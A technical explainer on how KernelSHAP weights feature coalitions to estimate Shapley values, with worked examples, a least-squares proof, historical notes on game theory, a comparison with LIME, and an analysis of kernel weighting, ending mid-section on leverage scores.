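# How KernelSHAP weights and chooses feature coalitions, and how it differs from LIME

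## What KernelSHAP sets out to compute

KernelSHAP explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the model's inputs. If a bank's model computes a loan amount for an applicant, for example, KernelSHAP assigns a share of that amount to each input, such as income, existing debt and age. These shares are estimates of Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced KernelSHAP as part of a wider framework, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The method estimates Shapley values with a weighted linear regression, and it differs from other methods in how it chooses and weights the data points of that regression. Both choices are hard to understand without a definition of Shapley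 values.

KernelSHAP explains a single prediction f(x), where f is the model and x is the instance, a particular list of feature values. The model turns such a list into a number, such as a price, a risk score or the probability of a class. It can be a neural network, a decision forest or anything else, since KernelSHAP only runs it on inputs and records the outputs. The explanation is local, meaning that it applies only to x, and the same feature may get a quite different share for another instance.

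### Switching features on and off

KernelSHAP finds what a feature contributes by removing groups of features and checking the model's output. A coalition is a subset S of the M features that keep their values from x, while the others count as removed. A string z of M digits records the coalition, with 1 for each feature kept and 0 for each one removed. In a four-feature example from *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025), the coalition of the first and third features is 1010.

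A feature can be a group of pixels as well as a single column of a table. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) uses the example of a black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels, cut into quarters. Each quarter is one feature and turns black when removed. The string 0110 stands for the picture with only its top right and bottom left quarters visible.

The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the removed features have to be replaced, and there are several ways to replace them.

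One way to fill in the removed features is to borrow values from background data, a set of rows that usually comes from the training set. For each background row, we overwrite the features in S with their values from x and run the model, then average the outputs over all the rows. This gives v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where x_S stands for the values of the present features and X_rest for random values of the others. With 100 background rows, computing a single v(S) takes 100 model runs. Researchers call v the marginal value function. It fills in the removed features without regard to the present ones, so a 19-year-old applicant may end up with thirty years of employment history.

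The conditional value function, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], averages the absent features only over values that occur with the present ones, so the 19-year-old gets the employment histories of 19-year-olds. Computing it requires estimating these conditional distributions, and the raw data seldom suffice. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider an instance whose feature values occur in no other row, which is common with continuous measurements. Conditioning on any one feature then leaves x as the only matching row, so every feature gets the same share of the credit, regardless of the model.

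Using a single reference input r, such as all zeros or the average row, takes the least compute. With v(S) = f(x_S, r_rest), each coalition needs only one model run, but the explanation depends on the choice of r.

In practice, KernelSHAP uses the marginal version. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) lists it that way in a comparison of 26 explanation methods, and the documentation of the Python library SHAP describes the same procedure. But Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP values through the conditional expectation, which they approximated with the marginal average by assuming that the features are independent. Jullum and colleagues emphasize this difference between the 2017 paper's definition and what its algorithm estimates.

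Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two value functions are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent. When features are correlated, the two can differ completely. Suppose, following an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, that a model has two features, P and Q, and outputs the square of Q, so P has no effect on the output. Half the rows in the data are (1, 1) and half are (1, 2), apart from one very rare row, (5, 5), which is the one to explain. Its output is 25, and the average output is about 2.5. The Shapley value, defined further below, assigns credit as follows.

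| How removed features are filled in | Output with only P present | Output with only Q present | Credit to P | Credit to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2.5 | 25 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Conditional | 25 | 25 | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| Single reference (1, 1) | 1 | 25 | 0 | 24 |

P equals 5 only when Q does, so knowing P is enough to know the output. The conditional version therefore gives half the credit to a feature the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi object that an auditor checking whether a model relies on a forbidden feature would draw the wrong conclusion. They found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression, where the conditional version gave non-zero credit to seven features that had no effect on the output.

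But the marginal version runs the model on rows like (5, 1), which do not exist. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming independence can produce very wrong explanations even for a simple linear model. Covert and colleagues also favour the conditional distribution, as the only choice consistent with the standard axioms of probability. The two camps are largely answering different questions. The marginal version measures what the model does with a feature, while the conditional version measures what the feature's value reveals about the output, and one v probably cannot answer both.

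The regression uses only the values v(S), so its weights cannot correct a badly chosen value function v. With perfect weights, it returns the exact Shapley values of whatever v it is given.

### From coalition outputs to one number per feature

A small example has four features, A, B, C and D, and a value function v(S) that adds 3 if A is present and 12 if B, C and D are all present. Of the 16 coalitions, seven have the value 0 and seven have the value 3. The coalition of B, C and D has the value 12, and the full set has the value 15.

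To find B's share of the 15, one could remove each feature from the full set and record the drop. This gives 3 for A and 12 for each of the others, for a total of 39, far more than the 15 available. One could also start with no features and add each one alone, but this gives 3 for A and 0 for the others, which leaves 12 unassigned. Both methods measure a feature's contribution to only one coalition, while the Shapley value averages its contributions across all of them.

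The Shapley value φᵢ is the average change in v when feature i is added, taken over all M! orders in which the features can be added one at a time. In the example, A adds 3 in every order, so its Shapley value is 3. B adds 12 if it comes after both C and D, and 0 otherwise. Each of B, C and D is the last of the three equally often, so B comes after the other two in 8 of the 24 orders, and its value is 12 × 8/24 = 4. C and D also get 4 by the same reasoning, and the four values add up to 15.

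Many orders put the same set of features ahead of i, so it saves work to group them. If the coalition S in front of i has s features, there are s! ways to arrange these and (M − s − 1)! ways to arrange the ones that come after. This gives the usual formula:

φᵢ = Σ [s! (M − s − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every coalition S without feature i. For B only two coalitions make a difference. The coalition of C and D has the coefficient 2! × 1!/4! = 1/12, the coalition of A, C and D has 3! × 0!/4! = 1/4, and 12 × (1/12 + 1/4) is again 4. (Readers who go back to the 2017 paper will find these factorials next to a difference written for coalitions that already contain i, which puts the count off by one; van Batenburg restates the formula correctly.)

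*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) writes the same coefficient as 1 divided by the product of M and the number of size-s coalitions without i. In this form, the Shapley value averages the change within each coalition size, then averages those results with equal weight for every size. B's average change is 0 when it joins no features or one, 4 when it joins two (12 in one case out of three), and 12 when it joins three. The mean of 0, 0, 4 and 12 is 4. The single coalition of size 3 therefore has as much weight in B's value as the three coalitions of size 2 combined.

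### Why these numbers and not others

Lundberg and Lee justify the choice by listing properties that attributions should have. The first, local accuracy, requires the base value φ₀ (the output v(∅) with every feature removed) plus all the attributions to equal f(x) exactly. In the example, 0 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 15. Missingness requires that a feature absent from the instance gets zero, such as a word that does not occur in the text being explained. This condition has no effect for a table row with every column filled in.

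Consistency requires that if feature i contributes at least as much to every coalition in a second model as in the first, its attribution must not be lower in the second. For example, if the joint bonus for B, C and D rises from 12 to 18, B's contribution grows in some coalitions and shrinks in none, so its share must not fall, and it rises from 4 to 6.

Lundberg and Lee's Theorem 1 states that, once the way of removing features is fixed, the Shapley values are the only additive attributions with all three properties. The theorem relies on a 1985 result by the game theorist H. Peyton Young, who also required symmetry, meaning that features which contribute equally to every coalition get equal amounts. Van Batenburg shows with a counterexample that this condition is necessary, although Lundberg and Lee thought it redundant. The counterexample removes the features one at a time in a fixed order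 and credits each with the drop in output that its removal causes. This scheme has all three properties because the drops add up to the total, absent features get nothing, and a larger contribution never gets less credit. If v is 0 for the empty coalition, 1 for either of two features alone and 3 for both, the first removal lowers the output from 3 to 1 and the second from 1 to 0. The scheme therefore credits two interchangeable features with 2 and 1, while their Shapley values are 1.5 each.

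Van Batenburg proves that the Shapley values are the only solution when symmetry is added and both symmetry and consistency are restricted to the features present in the instance. This corrects the theorem without changing the method.

A more serious limit is that the theorem takes v as given and doesn't help in choosing it. Each way of removing features has its own unique Shapley values, and these can differ widely. Sundararajan and Najmi call the uniqueness result meaningless for this reason, which is a little strong, since the theorem does settle how to divide the output once v is fixed.

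### A linear stand-in for the model

So far nothing has involved a regression. The link is that one can read the attributions as the coefficients of a small linear model over the zeros and ones of a coalition:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_M z_M

Here zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if not. This function is the linear surrogate, a simple function that approximates f near one instance. Lundberg and Lee call every method whose explanation has this form an additive feature attribution method, and they found six existing methods of this kind.

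With the exact Shapley values as coefficients, the surrogate for the four-feature example is 3 for A plus 4 for each of B, C and D. It matches v for the empty coalition, for A alone, for B, C and D together, and for the full set. It can be far off for other coalitions. For B and C together, it gives 8, but the true value is 0. No linear function could match all 16 values, because the 12 comes from B, C and D acting jointly. Anyone fitting a surrogate therefore has to choose which coalitions it should match most closely, and they make that choice through the regression weights.

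The best-known earlier method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It too describes an instance by zeros and ones, which mark whether each word of a text or patch of an image is present. LIME makes perturbed samples by keeping a random number of the instance's components, chosen at random. It runs the model on each sample and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to samples closer to the original. To keep the explanation short, it first selects a limited number of components with the lasso, a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares. Lundberg and Lee observed that LIME's regression settings were heuristic and that its coefficients are not, in general, Shapley values. KernelSHAP keeps the regression,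 removes the complexity penalty, and replaces the proximity weights with the Shapley kernel, a weight that depends only on how many features are present.

### The number of coalitions

For four features, none of this machinery is necessary, since 16 evaluations give v in full and the formula then gives the Shapley values. But each additional feature doubles the number of evaluations. Ten features have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 coalitions, twenty have 1,048,576, and thirty have 1,073,741,824. Suppose the background data have 100 rows and one run of the model takes a millisecond. Exact Shapley values for a single prediction then take less than two minutes with ten features, about 29 hours with twenty, and about 3.4 years with thirty.

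With more than a modest number of features, one can evaluate only some of the coalitions and must estimate the Shapley values from those. Earlier methods did this by sampling orderings of the features and estimating each feature's value separately. KernelSHAP uses a regression, which estimates all the values together from every evaluated coalition. In tests on two decision-tree models, Lundberg and Lee found that the regression gave more accurate estimates with fewer runs of the model.

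## The weight of each coalition and the proof that it works

KernelSHAP finds the coefficients of the linear surrogate by weighted least squares. For each coalition S, it takes the gap between the actual output v(S) and the surrogate's output g(S), which is φ₀ plus the attributions of the features in S. It squares this gap and multiplies it by a weight k(s) that depends only on the coalition's size s. The regression then looks for the coefficients that make the total as small as possible:

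minimise Σ k(s) × [v(S) − g(S)]²

k(s) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

The sum covers every coalition, and C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of size s. The weight k(s) is the Shapley kernel. With this weight and no complexity penalty, the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values (Lundberg and Lee, Theorem 2). Adding a penalty would generally make the coefficients differ from the Shapley values.

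With four features, a coalition of one feature has weight k(1) = 3/(4 × 1 × 3) = 1/4, a pair has k(2) = 3/(6 × 2 × 2) = 1/8, and a trio has k(3) = 3/(4 × 3 × 1) = 1/4. A pair therefore has half the weight of a single feature or a trio.

### The two infinite weights

For the empty coalition and the full set, the denominator of the kernel is zero and the weight is infinite. Any gap at these two coalitions would make the total infinite, so the surrogate has to match them exactly:

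φ₀ = v(∅)

φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M = f(x)

The second line is local accuracy, which the regression therefore satisfies exactly, by construction. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2021) sums only over coalitions with at least one feature present and at least one removed, and states the two equations as separate constraints. This formulation is cleaner because it avoids multiplying an infinite weight by a gap of zero, which is undefined. It is also more practical because software can use the constraints to eliminate two of the unknowns.

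In the four-feature example, φ₀ is 0 and the four attributions must add up to 15, so any three of them determine the fourth. The regression therefore has three free numbers to fit the outputs of the 14 remaining coalitions.

### Why the solution is the Shapley value

The proof takes a little calculus and some counting. It is easier with the kernel in a different form, which Pei (2018) uses in *Shapley, LIME and SHAP*:

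k(s) = 1 / [M × C(M − 2, s − 1)]

To see that this is the same number, we can count in two ways the choices of a coalition of size s, a feature i inside it and a feature j outside it. If we pick the coalition first, there are C(M, s) × s × (M − s) choices. If we pick i and j first, and then the other s − 1 members from the remaining M − 2 features, there are M × (M − 1) × C(M − 2, s − 1). The two counts are equal, so we can replace the first with the second in the denominator of the weight, and the factor M − 1 cancels. C(M − 2, s − 1) is the number of coalitions of size s that contain i but not j.

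At the minimum, the derivative of the weighted total with respect to each attribution has to balance the constraint on their sum. This gives one equation per feature, its normal equation:

Σ k(s) × [v(S) − g(S)] = λ, summed over the coalitions S that contain i

The Lagrange multiplier λ, which accounts for the constraint, is the same for every feature. If the left side were larger for feature i than for feature j, moving a little credit from j to i would lower the weighted total.

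Now subtract the equation for j from the equation for i. The λ disappears, and so does every coalition that contains both features. The coalitions that remain contain exactly one of the two, and they come in pairs. For each coalition T with neither i nor j, there is one coalition T ∪ {i} and one coalition T ∪ {j}. Both have the same size and therefore the same weight, and the surrogate's outputs for them differ by φᵢ − φⱼ. Writing t for the size of T, we get

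(φᵢ − φⱼ) × Σ k(t + 1) = Σ k(t + 1) × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j})]

where both sums run over all coalitions T without i and j.

The kernel's form simplifies the sum on the left. There are C(M − 2, s − 1) coalitions of size s that contain i but not j, and each has the weight 1/[M × C(M − 2, s − 1)], so together they contribute 1/M. The sizes run from 1 to M − 1, so the whole sum is (M − 1)/M. Dividing both sides by it gives the difference between any two attributions. To get this difference, one averages the gain from having i instead of j within each coalition size, then takes the unweighted mean of those averages over the M − 1 sizes.

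This is enough to solve the four-feature example. On its own, A gives an output 3 higher than B does. The difference is also 3 when either C or D is added to each. With both C and D added, A gives 3 and B gives 12, so A is 9 lower. The mean of 3, 3 and −9 is −1, so A's attribution must be 1 less than B's. Swapping B for C or D never changes the output, so B, C and D have equal attributions. The four attributions add up to 15, so A's must be 3 and the others 4 each.

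For a general formula, add up φᵢ − φⱼ over all features j. The result is M × φᵢ minus the sum of all the attributions, and the constraint sets that sum at f(x) − v(∅). Hence

φᵢ = (1/M) × [f(x) − v(∅) + Σⱼ (φᵢ − φⱼ)]

The remaining step is to find how much each output v(S) contributes to φᵢ. If S contains i, then v(S) appears with a plus sign once for every feature j outside S, which is M − s times. Each appearance has the coefficient k(s) × M/(M − 1), and the 1/M in front of the bracket reduces this to k(s)/(M − 1). The total coefficient is (M − s) × k(s)/(M − 1), or 1/[s × C(M, s)]. If S does not contain i, then v(S) appears with a minus sign once for every feature j in S, which is s times, and the total coefficient is −1/[(M − s) × C(M, s)]. The constraint directly gives the empty coalition and the full set coefficients of −1/M and 1/M, which fit the same two expressions.

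The Shapley formula has the same coefficients. When S contains i, v(S) is the output after i joins the other s − 1 members, so its coefficient is (s − 1)! (M − s)!/M!, which equals 1/[s × C(M, s)]. When S does not contain i, v(S) is the output before i joins and is subtracted, so its coefficient is −s! (M − s − 1)!/M!, which equals −1/[(M − s) × C(M, s)]. Since the coefficients match for every coalition, the regression and the Shapley formula give the same attributions for every value function v.

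For four features, the numbers are as follows.

| Coalition size | Number of coalitions | Kernel weight | Coefficient of v(S) if S contains the feature | Coefficient of v(S) if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | – | −1/4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/12 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/8 | 1/12 | −1/12 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/12 | −1/4 |
| 4 | 1 | infinite | 1/4 | – |

For B, the full set contributes 15/4, the coalition of B, C and D contributes 12/12, and the coalition of A, C and D contributes −3/4. The other six coalitions with an output of 3 cancel out, since three are added and three are subtracted. The sum is 3.75 + 1 − 0.75 = 4.

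We still need to show that the point where the derivatives balance is a minimum, and the only one. Suppose we change the Shapley values by amounts d₁ to d_M that add up to zero, which keeps the constraint satisfied. The same counting as before shows that the weighted total rises by exactly (M − 1)/M × (d₁² + … + d_M²). Any such change makes the fit worse, so the Shapley values are the only solution.

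The weighted total need not be small, even at the best fit. In the example it is 90 there, with 12 coming from the single features, 30 from the pairs and 48 from the trios. If we give 6 to A and 3 to each of the others, the total rises by 9 to 99, which matches the formula (3/4 × 12 = 9). The other 90 comes from the joint effect of B, C and D. When the regression includes all coalitions, the attributions are exact however badly the surrogate fits the individual outputs.

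### An older result from game theory

Abraham Charnes and three co-authors published the link between least squares and the Shapley value in a 1988 volume on econometrics, long before KernelSHAP. They were looking for ways to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game. According to Faigle and Grabisch (2016), in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*, Charnes and his co-authors solved the constrained regression for any positive weights that depend only on coalition size, and obtained the Shapley value as a special case.

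The idea may go back another twenty years. *The Least Square Values and the Shapley Value for Cooperative TU Games* credits M. Keane, later a co-author of Charnes, with posing and solving a closely related problem in 1968. Keane subtracted the average gap from each gap v(S) − g(S), then minimised the weighted sum of the squares. When the weights depend only on coalition size, this average is the same for every division of a given total, so subtracting it does not change the solution.

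The proof above works for the general case with hardly any changes. If we replace k(s) with another weight q(s), the difference φᵢ − φⱼ is still an average of the gains from having i instead of j, but the coalition sizes no longer count equally. Size s gets a share proportional to q(s) × C(M − 2, s − 1). Pei notes that Charnes and his co-authors called the resulting attributions generalised Shapley values.

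The attributions depend a lot on how the coalitions are weighted. In the four-feature example, the four comparisons of A with B give gains of 3, 3, 3 and −9. If every coalition has the same weight, the mean gain is 0, so A and B get the same attribution, and all four features end up with 3.75. These attributions satisfy local accuracy, but A gets more than the 3 it adds in every coalition.

Faigle and Grabisch report Hammer and Holzman's finding that the regression with equal weights and without the two constraints yields the Banzhaf value, another measure from game theory. The Banzhaf value averages a feature's contributions over all coalitions with equal weight. In the example, it gives 3 to each of the four features. If φ₀ is also free, the best fit sets it to −3, and the surrogate predicts 9 for the full set, while the model outputs 15.

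The general solution also shows that, among weights of this type, only the Shapley kernel and its constant multiples give the Shapley values. In the Shapley values, every coalition size has the same share in φᵢ − φⱼ, so q(s) × C(M − 2, s − 1) must be the same for all sizes. Multiplying all the weights by a constant does not change the solution, and the factor M − 1 in Lundberg and Lee's formula is such a constant for any given number of features.

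The kernel is easy to invert by mistake. Faigle and Grabisch quote the special case from 1988 with a weight of C(M − 2, s − 1), when it should be 1 divided by that number. With four features, this formula gives coalitions of one, two and three features weights of 1, 2 and 1, so pairs count most instead of least. The regression then returns 4.5 for A and 3.5 for each of the others.

Faigle and Grabisch's main theorem shows that every linear value, meaning every rule whose attributions are linear functions of the outputs v(S), is the solution of some least-squares problem with linear constraints. The proof in this direction is almost trivial, because one can take the attributions themselves as the target and minimise the distance to them. Being a least-squares solution therefore doesn't distinguish Shapley values from other linear values. The case for Shapley values has to come from their properties,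 such as local accuracy and consistency, and the regression is a way to compute them.

### From LIME's objective to KernelSHAP

In a short workshop paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) started from LIME's objective, a weighted measure of fit plus a penalty for complexity, and asked which loss, weight and penalty would give attributions with the properties they wanted. They arrived at the same formula as in the 2017 paper, including the infinite weights for the empty and full coalitions. They called the attributions "expectation Shapley values"; the name SHAP came later. The 2016 paper still listed symmetry among its assumptions.

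Lundberg and Lee had an informal reason to expect such a kernel to exist. The Shapley value is a difference of averages, with outputs that include feature i counted positively and outputs that exclude it counted negatively. An average is also the solution to a least-squares problem, since the mean of a set of numbers is the value with the smallest total squared distance to them. They therefore found it natural to look for weights that would make a linear regression reproduce the Shapley values. This argument makes the result plausible but does not determine which kernel to use.

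They seem to have found the result without knowing of the earlier work. None of the 2016 paper's seven references is to the least-squares literature in game theory. According to a footnote in the 2017 paper, they came across an equivalent formulation from econometrics, by Charnes and his co-authors, while preparing the manuscript.

The mathematical core of KernelSHAP was thus already known, as Pei states. Lundberg and Lee added the connection to LIME and, with it, a practical use. Game theorists had used the regression to characterise the Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee used it to estimate Shapley values by fitting it to a sample of coalitions, as LIME fits its model to perturbed inputs.

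### The published proof and its gaps

The first proof of the kernel that Lundberg and Lee submitted was weak. In the published reviews of their 2017 paper, a referee who recommended acceptance called this supplementary proof "incomplete and hastily written". The proof was a computer check for functions of up to 10 inputs. Its code ran the regression and the classic Shapley formula on one specific model and confirmed that the results agreed. The code also called several functions whose source was missing, so the referee could not follow everything it did.

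The referee explained that a proper check would compare the weights each method gives to the outputs v(S), coalition by coalition, as the proof above does. Both methods compute each attribution as a weighted sum of these outputs, so if the weights match, the methods agree for every model. Agreement on a single model is much weaker evidence, since differences in the weights could cancel. With 10 features there are 1,024 outputs per model, and one test covers only one combination of them. Even a full comparison of the weights for up to 10 features would not have proved the result for 11. In a revised note, the referee recorded that the authors had corrected the issues.

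The proof Lundberg and Lee later published is a real derivation, but it skips a step, as van Batenburg found in a 2025 bachelor's thesis in mathematics at the University of Amsterdam. Lundberg and Lee replace the two infinite weights with a finite number c, solve the regression, and show that the solutions approach the Shapley values as c goes to infinity. But the theorem is about the regression with infinite weights. They assume without argument that the solution to that regression is the limit of the finite-c solutions, which is not true of minimisation problems in general. Van Batenburg suggests that Berge's maximum theorem might supply the missing step.

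Van Batenburg's own proof treats the infinite weights as constraints from the start, so it needs no limit. The constraints eliminate φ₀ and the attribution of the last feature, leaving an ordinary regression with M − 1 unknowns. Solving it requires inverting a matrix which, with the Shapley kernel, has 2(M − 1)/M on the diagonal and (M − 1)/M everywhere else. For four features, these numbers are 3/2 and 3/4. Van Batenburg writes down the inverse, checks that the solution is a minimum, and shows that the coefficient of each v(S) matches the Shapley formula, with separate cases for whether S contains feature i and whether it contains the eliminated feature.

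The thesis also covers instances that lack some features to begin with, a case the original theorem handles loosely. Van Batenburg runs the regression only over the features that are present, so the M in the kernel must be the number of present features, not of all features the model could use.

The missing step in Lundberg and Lee's proof is harmless. Subtracting the normal equations of i and j removes the terms for the empty coalition, which contains neither feature, and the full set, which contains both. The differences between the attributions therefore do not depend on c and are exact even when c is small. Only φ₀ and the overall level of the attributions depend on c, and both approach the values that satisfy the constraints as c grows. In the four-feature example, c = 1 gives φ₀ = −2.24, with attributions of 2.70 for A and 3.70 for each of the others. With c = 100, φ₀ is −0.06 and the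 attributions are 2.996 and 3.996.

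## Why very small and very large coalitions weigh most

The Shapley kernel weights coalitions very unevenly. With 15 features, the number Lundberg and Lee used when they plotted the kernel, a coalition of one feature weighs 1,716 times as much as a coalition of seven. The proof shows that these weights work, but it doesn't make their shape intuitive. Counting how many coalitions of each size help to compare two features explains the shape better than the common claim that the smallest and largest coalitions are the most informative. That claim is true only of some models, while the kernel is the same for all of them.

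### The weight of one coalition and the weight of a size

The weight k(s) belongs to one coalition. The total weight of a size is k(s) times the number of coalitions of that size. This number, C(M, s), also appears in the denominator of the kernel and cancels, which leaves

total weight of size s = (M − 1) / [s × (M − s)]

The table below gives the weights for ten features, with one row for each coalition size. Sizes s and 10 − s have the same figures.

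| Coalition size | Number of coalitions | Weight of one coalition | Total weight of the size | Share of all weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 19.6% |
| 2 or 8 | 45 | 0.0125 | 0.5625 | 11.0% |
| 3 or 7 | 120 | 0.00357 | 0.429 | 8.4% |
| 4 or 6 | 210 | 0.00179 | 0.375 | 7.4% |
| 5 | 252 | 0.00143 | 0.36 | 7.1% |

With 10 features, a coalition of size 1 weighs 70 times as much as one of size 5. But there are about 25 times as many coalitions of size 5, so the total weight of the size-1 coalitions is only 2.8 times that of the size-5 coalitions. With 100 features, a coalition of size 1 weighs about 2.5 × 10²⁸ times as much as one of size 50, while the total weight for size 1 is about 25 times the total for size 50.

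Sizes 1 and 9 together hold 39% of the weight in 20 of the 1,022 coalitions. To get this share for any number of features, we need the total weight of all sizes. Covert and Lee leave this total as a sum to compute numerically, but it can be simplified by splitting the fraction:

1 / [s × (M − s)] = (1/M) × [1/s + 1/(M − s)]

As s runs from 1 to M − 1, each of the two terms in the bracket takes the values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/(M − 1). If H is the sum of these values, the total weight of all sizes is 2(M − 1)H/M. Sizes 1 and M − 1 have a total weight of 1 each, so their combined share is

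M / [(M − 1) × H]

This share is 73% for four features, 39% for ten, 20% for a hundred and 13% for a thousand. It falls slowly because H grows about as fast as the logarithm of M. With 100 features, 200 of the roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ coalitions still have a fifth of the weight.

Confusing the two kinds of weight skews the random sample of coalitions. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (Olsen and Jullum, 2024) describes the standard procedure, which draws a coalition size and then picks that many features at random. This draw has to use sizes in proportion to their total weights, k(s) × C(M, s). With ten features, using k(s) alone would draw sizes 1 and 9 about 84% of the time instead of 39%.

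### The usual explanation and a test of it

The usual explanation is that a feature's effect is easiest to see in isolation. The LMU Munich lecture slides *SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanation) Values* (SLDS LMU) and the documentation of the explanation library Alibi, *KernelSHAP* (Seldon), both give this explanation. Adding only feature i to the empty coalition changes the output by i's solo effect, and removing only i from the full set changes it by i's leave-one-out effect. The output of a coalition with half the features mixes the effects of many features.

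If this were the whole reason for the weights, we could drop the middle sizes without losing much. Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023), in *Shaping Up SHAP*, worked out what happens when the regression includes only sizes 1 and M − 1. All these coalitions have the same weight, so the weights have no effect. For the coalition with i alone, the gap between output and surrogate is i's solo effect minus φᵢ. For the coalition without i, the constraint on the sum makes the gap φᵢ minus i's leave-one-out effect. The regression therefore minimises

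Σ [(φᵢ − solo effect of i)² + (φᵢ − leave-one-out effect of i)²]

Without the constraint, the best φᵢ would be the average of the two effects. These averages do not usually add up to f(x) − v(∅), so the regression shifts all of them by the same amount until they do.

With three features, this gives the exact Shapley values because the regression includes only coalitions of sizes 1 and 2. The LMU slides explain a prediction of 2,573 from humidity, temperature and wind speed, with a base value of 4,515. Temperature has a solo effect of −1,428 and a leave-one-out effect of −1,877, which average −1,652.5. The three features' averages add up to −1,939 instead of the required −1,942, so each attribution falls by 1. Temperature's attribution is then −1,653.5, which matches the slides' −1,654 after rounding.

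With four features, the shortcut can fail. In the running example, where A adds 3 and B, C and D jointly add 12, A's solo and leave-one-out effects are both 3. B, C and D each have a solo effect of 0 and a leave-one-out effect of 12, for an average of 6. The four averages add up to 21, which is 6 more than the correct total of 15, so the regression subtracts 1.5 from each feature. This gives 1.5 for A and 4.5 for each of the others, while the Shapley values are 3 for A and 4 for each of the others.

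The error comes from the joint bonus. Each feature that helps earn the bonus has a solo effect of zero and a leave-one-out effect equal to the whole bonus, so the average credits it with half. Half is the correct share when the bonus takes two features, but when it takes three, the correct share is a third. The equal shift removes the excess by subtracting the same amount from every feature, including A, which has nothing to do with the bonus. If a model's features interact only in pairs, the averages are already the Shapley values and no shift is necessary. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) cites a related result by Mayer and Wüthrich, who proved that KernelSHAP is exact for such models when every sampled coalition is paired with its complement.

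The smallest and largest coalitions can also give no information about which features matter. Suppose a model has ten features and outputs 1 if at least five of the first nine are present, and 0 otherwise. The tenth feature has no effect. Every single-feature coalition has output 0, and every coalition missing one feature has output 1, so all solo and leave-one-out effects are zero. A fit using only coalitions of sizes 1 and 9 gives each feature 0.1, including the tenth. The Shapley values are 1/9 for each of the first nine features and 0 for the tenth.

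Real models often behave better than this. Kelodjou and colleagues compared the two-size fit with exact values for three kinds of model on each of five datasets. One of their measures was R², which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a fit no better than giving every feature the same attribution. Mean R² was at least 0.94 in eight of the 15 cases, including all three models of Boston house prices, but only 0.02 for a random forest that predicts credit-card defaults and −0.07 for a support vector machine that classifies dry beans.

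Kelodjou and colleagues also compared how the two methods rank the features. Their conclusion that the rankings are almost the same seems too strong, because the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) averaged 0.64 in the worst case, so roughly 18% of feature pairs were in the wrong order. The credit-card results also come from only ten predictions, because exact values take so long to compute.

So the extreme coalitions are enough for some models and fail badly for others, but the kernel depends only on the number of features. The reason for its shape must therefore apply to every model.

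### Why every size counts equally

Very small and very large coalitions weigh most because of how the regression compares two features, i and j. As proved in the previous section, only coalitions that contain exactly one of the two affect the comparison, and at each size, those with i but not j have a combined weight of 1/M. For ten features, this works out as follows.

| Coalition size | Coalitions with i but not j | Their combined weight | Share of coalitions with exactly one of i and j |
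|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 20% |
| 2 or 8 | 8 | 0.1 | 36% |
| 3 or 7 | 28 | 0.1 | 47% |
| 4 or 6 | 56 | 0.1 | 53% |
| 5 | 70 | 0.1 | 56% |

Only one coalition of size 1 contains i but not j, namely i alone, while 70 coalitions of size 5 do. For both sizes to count equally, the single coalition must weigh 70 times as much as each coalition of size 5, which is the ratio in the first table.

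The factor of 70 is the product of two ratios. There are 25.2 times as many coalitions of size 5 as of size 1, and a coalition of size 5 is about 2.8 times as likely to separate a given pair of features. A coalition of one feature separates 9 pairs, since it sets that feature apart from each of the nine others, while a coalition of five separates 25 pairs, since it sets each of its members apart from each of the five features outside it. If the weights corrected only for the number of coalitions, every size would have the same total weight. The smallest and largest sizes get more total weight to make up for their coalitions separating a given pair less often.

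If all coalitions drawn from ten features had the same weight, the middle sizes would dominate the comparison between features i and j. Size 5 would account for 27% of it, and sizes 1 and 9 for 0.4% each.

The voting model shows that giving each coalition size an equal share is correct. Replacing the feature that has no effect with a voting feature changes the output only when exactly four of the other eight voting features are present, which makes a coalition of size 5. The gain is 1 in all 70 comparisons at that size and always 0 at the other eight sizes. The mean over the nine sizes is 1/9, which is exactly the difference between the two features' Shapley values. This difference comes entirely from the size-5 coalitions, which have the smallest individual weights.

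The equal shares come from the Shapley value's average over all orders of the features. In any order, the first s features form a coalition of size s, so each order produces exactly one coalition of every size. A particular coalition of size s forms the start of only one in every C(M, s) orders, so it comes up less often when there are many others of the same size.

### How much one coalition can move the fit

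The same fraction, 1/C(M, s), is the leverage score of a coalition S. This score measures how much the surrogate's output g(S) changes if v(S) rises by 1 and all other outputs stay the same. If the score is 1, g(S) also rises by 1, and if it is near 0, g(S) hardly changes.

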